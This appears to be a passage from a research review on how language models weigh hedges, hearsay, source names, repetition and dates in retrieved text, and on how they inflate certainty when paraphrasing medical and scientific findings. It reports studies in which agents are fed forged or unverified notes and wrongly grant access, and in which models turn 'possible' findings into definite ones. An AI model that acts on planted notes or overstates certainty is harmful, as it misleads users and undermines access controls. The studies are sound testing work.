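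Even an answer that a model was highly confident in before reading a passage can be wrong. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. With no document, it answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when the model was trained but wrong by the time of the study. A page that correctly named somebody else would contradict that answer, and the word "reportedly" on the page would not be a good reason for the model to go back to Biden.

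*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that combines the model's own knowledge with retrieved text, using the operator's estimate of how often that text is likely to be right. The suggested values are 0.25 for unverified text, 0.5 for mostly reliable text and at least 0.9 for a curated collection. This gives the system a prior for a whole collection, which a hedge inside one passage could then adjust. But the system still depends on what the model knows. The model wrongly named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's adviser in all six runs, and such consistency looks the same as well-founded confidence. On the drug-dosage questions from *ClashEval*, where the model knew little, no setting gave a low error rate.

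### Can models see from the content that a claim deserves doubt?

Markers would matter less if models could recognise bad information without them. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a news source, whose name varied, had given a particular figure. That figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. A model with some knowledge of the subject ought to move more towards figures that improve its first answer than towards figures that worsen it. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models moved about equally towards both. Newer and larger models did somewhat better.

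*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 27 models, most of which could not reliably distinguish helpful outside information from harmful. Most also trusted a claim more when it came from a document than from the user, and post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, strengthened this preference. Models that base trust on where text appears in the input could favour a hedged document over a well-informed user, although the study did not test hedges.

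Medicine offers an extreme case, since *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found that leading models accepted invented evidence for dangerous treatments and answered without caveats.

Kurfali and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three incompatible statements in long documents and asked models about them. The models almost always chose one and answered confidently, without indicating that the statements conflicted. Noticing the conflict required no outside knowledge, which ought to have made it easier. *BLUFF-1000*, a test of how RAG systems express uncertainty, also found that the systems often did not sound less certain as the evidence got worse.

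If models are this poor at detecting problems from content alone, an explicit marker of uncertainty may be their only warning. These results do not show whether models would respond to one. A model that misses a contradiction between two unhedged sentences might still respond properly to "this figure is unconfirmed", because that requires much less inference.

The table shows what each group of researchers varied. Only Shayegh and colleagues varied the certainty of retrieved claims and measured whether answers changed with it, so the direct evidence on hedged passages comes largely from one study of eight models.

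| Study | What the researchers varied | Is it a test of markers? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2023) | The words leading into the answer | Yes, but the markers qualify no claim |
| Shayegh and colleagues | The certainty expressed in the passage | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | The relevance and reliability of evidence | Partly, through dates and source credibility |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | The size of the error and the named source | Only of source names |
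| Wu and colleagues | The answer in the document | No |
| *It's Not Always Sycophancy* | The model's uncertainty when a user disagrees | No |
| Kurfali and Östling | The position, repetition and layout of contradictory statements | No |

### Evidence quality, repetition and order

A search usually returns several documents, so a model has to weigh a doubtful claim against others. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built a dataset called GroupQA to study how models combine documents. GPT-4o wrote yes-or-no questions on 95 topics, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" For each question, Naphade searched Google for both the claim and its denial, and took the most relevant paragraph from each page. The dataset has 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question, with nearly equal numbers of documents supporting "yes" and "no".

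Two models labelled the side each document took and graded it as strong, medium or weak evidence, based on features such as citations, data or expert testimony. About three quarters of the documents were graded weak. The grades could have been used to test whether models give more weight to better evidence, but Naphade judged them too subjective to use in the experiments. GroupQA also leaves out source names, dates and web addresses. The paper concludes that models rely on cues such as repetition instead of judging the quality of evidence. Its experiments support the claim about repetition but did not compare strong evidence with weak.

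Naphade tested repetition by giving each model up to ten documents, all opposing its initial answer, on 200 randomly chosen questions. The documents came from different pages in one condition and were paraphrases of a single page in the other. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
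| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often after paraphrased copies than after different documents, even though copies add no evidence. With only one or two documents, Llama changed its answer more often when they were different, but paraphrases had the larger effect as more were added. When models changed their answers, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases.

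Part of the gap may come from the number of documents available. GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side on average, whereas a model can generate any number of paraphrases. If some questions ran out of different documents before reaching ten, the paraphrase condition had more supporting text. That would weaken the claim that repetition sways models more than variety does, though being swayed by extra copies would still be a flaw.

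If repeated copies of a claim can sway a model, it might treat a claim hedged with "possibly" as established when many pages repeat it, even if it correctly gives the claim less weight when reading each page alone. GroupQA did not vary hedges, so nobody has shown this with the dataset, but a test that uses a single hedged passage would miss it.

Repetition had less effect when the input showed that the question was disputed. If the input began with one document on each side, it took more additional evidence to change the models' answers, and extra paraphrases soon stopped having much effect. Different documents then influenced Llama more than paraphrases did, but paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on smaller models. Naphade suggests that search systems should deliberately retrieve dissenting documents and remove duplicates.

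Document order had a comparatively small effect. With one document supporting its original answer and one against it, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep that answer when the supporting document came first. Shuffling the documents would reduce this bias on average.

Naphade also reports that larger models shift less, but how much less is unclear. The paper measures how far a model's probability of "yes" shifts after it reads all the documents, and gives average shifts of 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, a tenfold difference. Yet a curve fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models suggests a much smaller effect of size, predicting shifts of about 0.15 at 8 billion parameters and 0.12 at 70 billion. The 0.075 and 0.0074 figures nearly match the change in each model's average probability, in which upward and downward shifts cancel out, so they may understate how much Llama's probability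 shifted on individual questions.

Models did detect conflicts at least 89.8% of the time, and they identified which side each document took at least 76.2% of the time. This seems inconsistent with Kurfali and Östling's finding that models almost never signal uncertainty about contradictory text. The results probably differ because Naphade's prompt asked which side each document supported. A model may identify a contradiction when asked to, but not mention it when answering an ordinary question.

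The models were much worse at reporting what had influenced them. Naphade asked Llama which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama named the right one on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the models' probabilities. Naphade takes this as a sign that the reasoning only justified conclusions the models had already reached. But the prompt asked for reasoning after the model had given its first response, so the result may be weak evidence about models that reason before they answer, as most leading models now do.

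## Which kinds of marker do models heed?

Hedges such as "probably" usually change models' decisions more than hearsay markers such as "reportedly" do. In one experiment on provenance labels, most models acted the same way whoever had made a claim, while in another, 13 models consistently favoured some sources over others. These results differ mostly because the models had different additional information to go on.

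### One false claim in seven wordings

Kwon had five models act as an access-control agent. A user's clearance could be viewer, editor, admin or owner, from lowest to highest. For each request, the agent had to grant, deny or escalate, and Kwon told it to escalate if it could not reliably determine the clearance. One user, Alice, was a viewer, but the agent's only information about her clearance was a note describing her as an admin. Kwon worded this note in seven ways and measured how often the agent granted access that a viewer should not have.

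| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, with "a user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, with a forged "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
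| Hedged, with "a user thinks" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The figure of 0.81 is in effect a ceiling set by the mix of requests. The models granted everything up to admin level and refused only owner-level requests, which is what an agent that fully accepts the note would do.

Most models stayed at the ceiling with "a user states", but all five dropped to zero with "a user thinks", even though both phrases name the same source. Kwon concludes that the agents responded to the confidence of the phrasing rather than to the source.

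The conclusion about hedges is well supported, but the one about sources is weaker. Kwon also tried "Verified by IT", "HR has confirmed" and "Per the latest security audit", and all five models granted access as often as they did after a flat claim. But the flat claim had already led to as many wrong grants as possible, so a more authoritative source could not increase the number. The test could only detect an effect from a source that ought to lower trust. "A user states" is the only such source among the flat wordings, and it made a clear difference only for Haiku.

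When Kwon repeated the test with an agent that approves expenses, the hedges worked less well. The note overstated the remaining budget, and after any of the flat wordings every model wrongly approved 38% of the expenses. "Probably around" lowered this to 5% for Haiku but only to 33% for Sonnet, and had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. Stating that nobody had ever reconciled the figure lowered the rate to between 0 and 5% in all five models. "Probably around" may have been less effective partly because "probably around $5,000" can mean that the figure is approximate, which is close to Lakoff's original sense of a hedge, and an approximate figure is enough to approve an expense well below it.

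### "Reportedly" and other hearsay

Kwon then returned to access control and compared three wordings of each kind of marker. The five models' average rates of wrongly granting access ranged from 0.00 to 0.13 after "probably", "may" and "might", from 0.00 to 0.27 after statements that nobody had checked or confirmed the claim, and from 0.27 to 0.54 after "rumor has it", "someone said" and "reportedly". Every model wrongly granted access most often after hearsay.

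Much of that weakness comes from the word "reportedly", which produced wrong grants at the full rate of 0.81 in four models and at 0.68 in Llama. Haiku's average across the three hearsay phrases was 0.27, exactly a third of 0.81, so the other two phrases must have produced no wrong grants in that model.

Another test of nine hearsay phrases on three models found little consistency. In this test, the flat claim led to wrong grants 85% of the time.

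| Phrase | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sources say" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Reportedly" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| "Apparently" | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Allegedly" | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| "I heard" | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

A careful reader would also treat these phrases differently, since journalists use "reportedly" for claims they have decided to print, whereas "rumour has it" is close to a warning. But that reader would trust a claim with either phrase less than a flat statement from somebody in a position to know. The reader would also interpret "I heard" the same way from one day to the next, whereas the phrase has opposite effects on Sonnet and Llama, so a developer who swaps one for the other reverses its effect.

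More capable models did better. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.05 for hearsay, compared with 0.41 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.44 for the open model Qwen3 235B. An open model with 30 billion parameters granted access about as often after each kind of hedge as after a flat claim.

Newer models appear to discount hearsay, but only slightly. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. Jhang then gave them one more sentence, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". For example, the scene might be a man running along a station platform, and the statement might be that he is late for a train. A sentence about him checking his watch should raise the probability, and one about him wearing a tracksuit should lower it.

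In 15 tests of different models and settings, "learned" sentences moved the probability in the expected direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. Hearsay moved it less in 13 of the tests, but the difference was only 2.0 to 8.9 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average was 25.3 points for "learned" sentences and 19.9 for hearsay, a discount of about a fifth. Nobody knows the correct discount, and Jhang does not propose one. A fifth seems small, though, given that "you learned" implies that the sentence is true and "someone" could be anybody.

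GPT-6.1 Sol also discounted hearsay more when it opposed the statement than when it supported it. Supporting hearsay moved the model almost as much as a supporting learned fact (23.3 points versus 25.9), while opposing hearsay moved it a third less than an opposing learned fact (16.5 versus 24.7). Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same imbalance, but the older OLMo-2 7B showed the opposite one. Jhang noticed the imbalance only after seeing the results and did not test it formally.

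These results are compatible with Kwon's, since a discount of a fifth will rarely turn a "grant" into an "escalate". Grammatical evidentials may not help either. Jhang cites a 2026 study of Turkish by Karakaş and Şimşek, in which human readers consistently took account of the source's credibility, but the effect in language models was unstable and often reversed.

### What an "unverified" tag costs

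An agent biased towards granting access could have made the same wrong grants while ignoring the note. To rule this out, Kwon made Alice a real admin and had the note call her a viewer. After an unhedged note or a forged "system of record", all three tested models wrongly denied every request. When the note was hedged with "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama escalated instead, so they had been following its wording.

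GPT-4o mini denied every request, even when the note was hedged. This is less clearly a mistake than granting access on a hedged note would be. If wrongly granting access is worse than wrongly denying it, "Alice is probably only a viewer" is enough reason not to grant it, though escalating the request would have been better.

Many developers would rather attach a tag to a doubtful record than rewrite it. In a separate set of access requests, Kwon added a passive note that the clearance had been recorded earlier and never reconciled. The table shows how the note affected wrong grants when the record was false, and how often the agent escalated needlessly when the record was true.

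| Model | Wrong grants, no tag | Wrong grants, tag | Needless escalations, tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

Without the tag, no model escalated a request when the record was true, so the tag caused all the unnecessary escalations in the last column. In GPT-4o mini, the tag prevented no wrong grants and still made the model escalate 14% of the requests it should have decided. An explicit instruction not to trust the record eliminated wrong grants in every model, but only because the models then escalated every request, including those with true records.

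No agent could have avoided this trade-off altogether, because true and false records carried the same tag and the agent had nothing else to check them against. Becoming warier of false records therefore meant becoming warier of true ones too. Whether Haiku's caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong grant does and how valuable a human's time is.

The tag had no effect on GPT-4o mini and Qwen, which is odd because "recorded but never verified" had reduced their wrong grants to zero. Kwon's explanation is that a model can disregard a tag beside a confident record because the claim itself is unchanged, whereas doubt that is part of the claim is harder to separate from it. That may be right, but the experiments differed in their exact wording and requests as well as in the position of the marker.

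### When two sources disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied provenance labels by giving models contradictory information from two sources. They used invented people, buildings and organisations, so the models could not know the answers from training. In one example, two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, and the model has to say which date is right. One table might be attributed to the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other to a social media user. They gave 7,440 such pairs to 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, each in both orders because models often favour a table for its position.

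They measured source preference by comparing the model's answer with and without the source names:

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C).$$

Here $C$ is the pair of tables without sources, $C'$ is the same pair with sources, and $P(A)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer in table A. To take an example with invented numbers, if a model gives the first date a probability of 0.55 without sources and 0.80 when that date is attributed to the civil registry, its preference for the registry is +0.25. Averaging this difference over all the pairs gives the model's preference between two types of source.

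The models ranked government agencies highest, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so large numbers alone don't explain it. Age, gender and academic titles made little difference.

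Asking a model which of two sources is more credible cannot safely replace this test, because in 38 of 195 comparisons the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one its answers showed.

When two dates are equally plausible and no sources are given, the only sensible response is that the question can't be answered. When Schuster and colleagues added that option, seven of the models gave it a probability below 4%, with or without sources. Some larger models did use it. Without sources, Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% and Llama 3.1 70B gave it 44%. Naming the sources had an inconsistent effect, lowering the probability for Qwen2.5 32B but raising it for the 14B and 72B versions.

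Repeating a claim could overturn the ranking. The researchers set one government table against an opposing claim from social media, presented in three ways. When two users supplied separate copies of the same social media table, the average preference shifted by 33.9 points and every model preferred the social media claim. When a single table listed both users as sources, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government's claim. When one user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points.

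A second user might provide independent evidence, so some shift towards the majority would be reasonable. But a copy from the same user had nearly as large an effect, so the models did not use the matching source labels to avoid double counting. Schuster and colleagues later reduced the problem in one model by fine-tuning it.

A different experiment found that repetition had much less effect. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) showed models a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem. Repeating the message verbatim added little, but a different message proposing an answer did have an effect. These models could work on the problem themselves, whereas those choosing Sarah Kim's birthday had only the tables to consult. Whether that explains the difference is untested.

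### Dates, labels and position

Real notes come with several markers at once. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, separated the effects of four features by varying each independently. In each of 150 scenarios, the prompt gave a current, authoritative value and an outdated note that contradicted it. For example, the calendar might have a meeting in Room B while the note has it in Room A. The right answer was always the current value. The researchers changed four features of the outdated note:

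- **Label:** whether it appeared under a heading that identified it as notes.
- **Date:** whether its date was older or newer than that of the current value.
- **Authority:** whether it came from a plain source or an official-sounding one.
- **Position:** whether it came last or first.

These make 16 combinations, and the models received every scenario in all of them. A feature's effect is the rate at which the model followed the outdated note in the eight combinations with the misleading setting, minus the rate in the other eight. An effect of 0.56 therefore means that the misleading setting raised the rate by 56 percentage points, averaged over the other features.

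| Misleading setting | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "notes" label | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Falsely newer date | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
| Official-sounding source | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Outdated note first | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

The label helped models of every size, while an official-sounding source had only a modest influence. Putting the outdated note first misled the smallest Qwen model but slightly helped the two largest. The smallest Llama model showed no effect of position, so this difference between sizes may be specific to Qwen.

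The false date had the largest effect, and it misled the larger models most. The 8B model never followed a plain outdated note, but it always followed the note in the most misleading version of a related test. Reliance on the note jumped once it was dated a single day later than the calendar entry, then levelled off as the gap grew. The larger models read the dates correctly in a separate test, so they seem to be applying a sensible rule, that newer information replaces older, to a false date. Models that read dates poorly are partly protected from this error.

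Hu and Ramachandran call this account plausible but not established, since models of different sizes also differ in their training. The effect also doesn't grow steadily with size. The 1.7B model was less affected than the 0.6B one, and across Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters the effect rose from 0.06 to 0.53, then fell to 0.41.

Following the false date is also a more forgivable error than counting the same table twice. A person who saw a calendar entry from Monday and a note from Tuesday might well go to the room in the note. The calendar is the authoritative record, which should have counted against the note, but the models gave that marker little weight.

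The larger models could read dates, which helped them when the markers were informative. When the current and outdated items appeared together without markers, all four models were right less than half the time. Adding a source and a timestamp to each item raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.90 for the 4B model and from 0.41 to 0.95 for the 8B model, but only to 0.79 and 0.72 for the 0.6B and 1.7B models. Tagging the current value as "authoritative" reduced the influence of a note dated one day later by 42 points in the 4B model and 33 in the 8B model, but by 6 points or less in the smaller two. Removing the outdated item raised every model's accuracy to at least 0.95, so a small model needs the conflict resolved beforehand.

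### Does the source matter?

Kwon found that naming a source made almost no difference, while Schuster and colleagues found that models ranked sources consistently. The choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies included Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B. In Kwon's test, each of these models granted access equally often after a claim with no source, a claim from a user and a forged official claim. When Schuster and colleagues gave them two conflicting tables, both models clearly favored some sources over others.

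A more promising explanation is that Kwon's agents had only one source, so they had no better one to choose. Kwon tested this by adding a directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer. Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama then made no wrong grants and did not need to escalate. But the prompt called the directory authoritative and told the agent to verify the note against it. The test therefore shows that models can follow the better source when instructed to, but it doesn't show that they would have picked it out themselves.

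The rival information can be a single sentence rather than a second document. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, then asked again after adding a sentence saying that some source had chosen a particular wrong answer. They counted how often a model switched to that wrong answer on questions it had first answered correctly. Other versions described the source as "correct N% of the time".

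| Model | "A subject expert" | "Another AI assistant" | Correct 20% of the time | Correct 50% | Correct 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 11.1% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 18.1% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had ignored the source in Kwon's experiment, was 28 times as likely to follow an expert as another AI. Each prompt contained only one outside claim, but the model also had its own answer. Kawada and Kellis also found that the source mattered in arithmetic. All nine models they tested were more likely to adopt a wrong result when it was attributed to a tool instead of a user. The odds were multiplied by about 3 in the least affected model and by more than 100 in Llama 3.1 70B. In user messages, "My calculator showed" was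 more persuasive than "I believe the answer is", and hedged reports fell between the two in eight of the nine models.

Models seem to heed the source of a claim when they have another answer available, either from a second document or from their own knowledge. In Kwon's test, the model had no other information about Alice, so even a weak source was the best one it had. That explains why it was indifferent to the source, but it wasn't justified in being so, because it could always have escalated.

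The two studies also made different comparisons. Kwon compared a claim from a user with a claim that had no source. The models Schuster and colleagues tested preferred a table from an individual to an unattributed one, but the unattributed table was labelled "No source available", which is itself a warning. When the researchers removed that label, most models still preferred institutions to unattributed tables, though less strongly, and their response to individuals varied. The results roughly agree in the comparison closest to Kwon's.

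Models don't always give a source the weight its accuracy warrants. In Ravikiran and Vohra's test, Qwen followed a source that was right 20% of the time as readily as one that was right 90% of the time, which cannot be correct. GPT-5.4 was nearly indifferent to the source, even though it answered only 46% of the questions correctly by itself and so had good reason to defer to a source with 90% accuracy.

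Models seem to do worst when the text gives only a source's name and they have to judge its reliability themselves. Unlike "a subject expert" or "Civil Registry", the name of a news site does not indicate its credentials. Ashkinaze and colleagues attributed their figures to 132 real news outlets of varying reliability. The models could have kept their own earlier answers, but they updated hardly more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones. An outlet's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect, and newer and larger models were no better. Some models also misread the label itself. In *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how models trace claims back through a chain of sources, some of the twelve models identified every source correctly, while others classified relayed reports as first-hand testimony.

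Additional sources do not always improve a model's judgement. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models criticised a claim backed by impossible statistics when they reviewed it on its own. When the same claim appeared among four sources, they picked its source as the most credible 76 to 100% of the time, compared with 7 to 36% when the claim had minimal support. The models were asked to review the statistics only in the first task, which may partly explain why they judged the claim differently in the second.

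## Do hedges survive summarising and rewriting?

Qwen3 8B changed a radiologist's finding of possible COPD to definite COPD when asked only to paraphrase it. Belem and colleagues, who reported this example, measured how often language models make such changes and in which direction.

Their measure, certainty distortion (CD), is the share of rewrites whose expressed certainty differs from that of the source:

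$$\text{CD} = \frac{\text{number of rewrites with } \delta \neq 0}{\text{number of rewrites}}.$$

The overall rate is the sum of the rate at which rewrites sound surer than the source (certainty inflation) and the rate at which they sound less sure. To estimate the sign of the change in certainty, $\delta$, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts without being told which was the original. It rated whether one text sounded clearly surer, slightly surer, or no surer than the other. Its ratings were closer to the average human rating than a typical annotator's were.

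The source texts were 397 single-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained uncertainty markers. Five models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the research findings as a *New York Times* journalist would and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the expressed certainty and the ratio of increases to decreases.

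| Model | Research, paraphrase | Research, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Up/down, research | Up/down, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

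Four of the five models distorted fewer sentences when simplifying than when paraphrasing. The prompts may explain this, because the simplifying prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, which the paraphrasing prompt lacked.

The highest figures include many small changes, such as "we show" becoming "our findings demonstrate". Counting only clear differences lowers the rate for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4–16%. Shifts towards more certainty are still 1.4 to 1.8 times as common as shifts towards less in four of the five models. So models often change the certainty of a research finding slightly, but much less often present a guess as a fact.

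The measured distortion also depends on which model does the scoring. When Belem and colleagues repeated the scoring with an older, smaller classifier, it found distortion in 25 to 36% of research paraphrases, compared with 38 to 64% for GPT-5.4 mini. The classifier also removed the one clear exception to inflation. GPT-5.4 mini had rated Llama's X-ray paraphrases as lowering certainty more often than raising it, but the classifier rated them as raising it in 11.8% of cases and lowering it in only 1.2%.

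### Do models just pull everything towards the middle?

A sentence near either end of the certainty scale has more room to move toward the middle than away from it. A model that rewrote everything in a moderately confident tone would make hesitant sentences surer and confident ones less sure. To check for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the least certain quarter with the most certain quarter.

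Models generally raised the certainty of the most hesitant quarter of sentences more often than they lowered that of the most confident quarter, whereas drift towards the middle would have affected both about equally. For research findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the most hesitant sentences, and models lowered that of 20 to 50% of the most confident ones. For X-ray sentences, the models raised 25 to 30% of the hesitant ones and mostly lowered fewer than 16% of the confident ones. Llama was again an exception, lowering confident sentences at least as often as it raised hesitant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the research findings that were already the most confident. In one case, Gemini changed "we show" to "our analysis proves".

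### Repeated rewriting, larger models and whole documents

Text often passes through several rewrites. A hospital might use one model to summarise a report and another to turn the summary into a letter. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and they compared each result with the original.

Most of the change to research findings happened in the first rewrite, but the share of X-ray sentences made more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share made less certain stayed roughly constant, so the errors did not cancel out. In one sentence, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each change is small enough that a reader comparing only neighbouring versions could miss it. The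 X-ray sentences contained about three times as many uncertainty markers per 100 words as the research findings, so models had more to weaken or remove. This may explain the difference, but the two kinds of text also differ in other ways.

In news rewriting, larger models did better in some families. Distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7. It fell less between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (75.3%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (69.5%), and rose slightly from GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%) to GPT-5.4 (46.1%). In X-ray paraphrasing, larger models were not consistently better.

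The GPT totals include changes in both directions. GPT-5.4 made only 15.1% of findings sound surer in its news versions, which means that it made about 31% sound less sure. It made findings sound less sure about twice as often as surer, even when imitating a newspaper. On X-ray sentences, the same model mostly made findings sound surer. The tested models generally tend to increase certainty, but not every model does so on every task.

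The researchers also tested whole documents. Models paraphrased 500 abstracts or summarised each in one sentence, and they paraphrased or simplified the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. They changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims they kept from the abstracts, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5% of sentences, because most are plain descriptions ("The right lung is clear") that express little uncertainty. These results are more tentative than those for single sentences, because no independent annotators checked whether the judge matched and rated the claims correctly.

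### Newspaper style and shortening

Some of the added certainty in the news versions may come from models imitating journalism. In one source sentence, studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can be used to make a wound regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 began its version with "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase. If newspapers usually write this way, Claude Haiku 4.5 was following its instructions.

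Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to sentences from real news articles about the same findings. It detected a change of certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3 to 75.3% for the models. The researchers call this a check on magnitude, not a controlled comparison. The journalists had not received the models' instructions, and their articles may reflect other editorial aims or extra context, such as an interview with the scientist that might have justified more certainty than the paper expressed. Still, the gap makes it unlikely that the models merely reproduce what the average journalist does. Newspaper style also cannot explain why the models distorted certainty in 38 to 64% of plain paraphrases.

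Shortening is another possible cause, since a model may cut hedges to save words. Shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty, but news rewriting still increased inflation after the researchers controlled for length, similarity of meaning and the model used. Several models inflated certainty in about 45 to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length. Telling a model to keep the original length would therefore remove only part of the problem.

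People exaggerate too, often before journalists are involved. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the underlying journal articles and 668 news stories. They looked for stronger advice to readers, causal claims based on observational data, and claims about humans based on research on other species. According to a later replication study with the same title, a third or more of the releases went further than the journal article, and exaggeration in the release strongly predicted exaggeration in the news. Exaggerated releases were no more likely to get coverage. Press officers were not acting alone, because scientists approve these releases, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations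 and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*.

That rate of a third can't be compared with Belem and colleagues' 23.9%, because the two studies count different things. How often people exaggerate can also change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports an improvement after the 2014 findings came out, so the 2011 rate isn't a fixed human standard for judging models.

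### Dropping a hedge and widening a claim

A summary can keep every hedge and still claim too much. Suppose a paper contains the sentence "The drug may have reduced migraines among the 80 adults in this trial." Here are two faulty summaries:

- "The drug reduced migraines among the 80 adults in this trial." This drops the hedge but makes a claim about the same people.
- "The drug may reduce migraines." This keeps the hedge but extends the claim from 80 adults to everybody, including children and patients with other illnesses.

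The first is certainty inflation. The second widens the claim's scope, and a test that only compares how sure the texts sound could miss it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied the second kind of error. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and recorded whether the conclusions contained any of three broad forms:

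- a generic claim, which applies to a whole category without a number or quantifier ("parental warmth is protective");
- a result in the present tense, where the original described in the past tense what happened in one sample;
- a recommendation, where the original only described a result.

One trial compared weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide with a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks, and found that the drug improved control of blood sugar. In its summary, Llama 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses and the 26-week period and adding a claim about safety. Peters and Chin-Yee found that many of the claims that models had broadened still contained "may" or "suggests".

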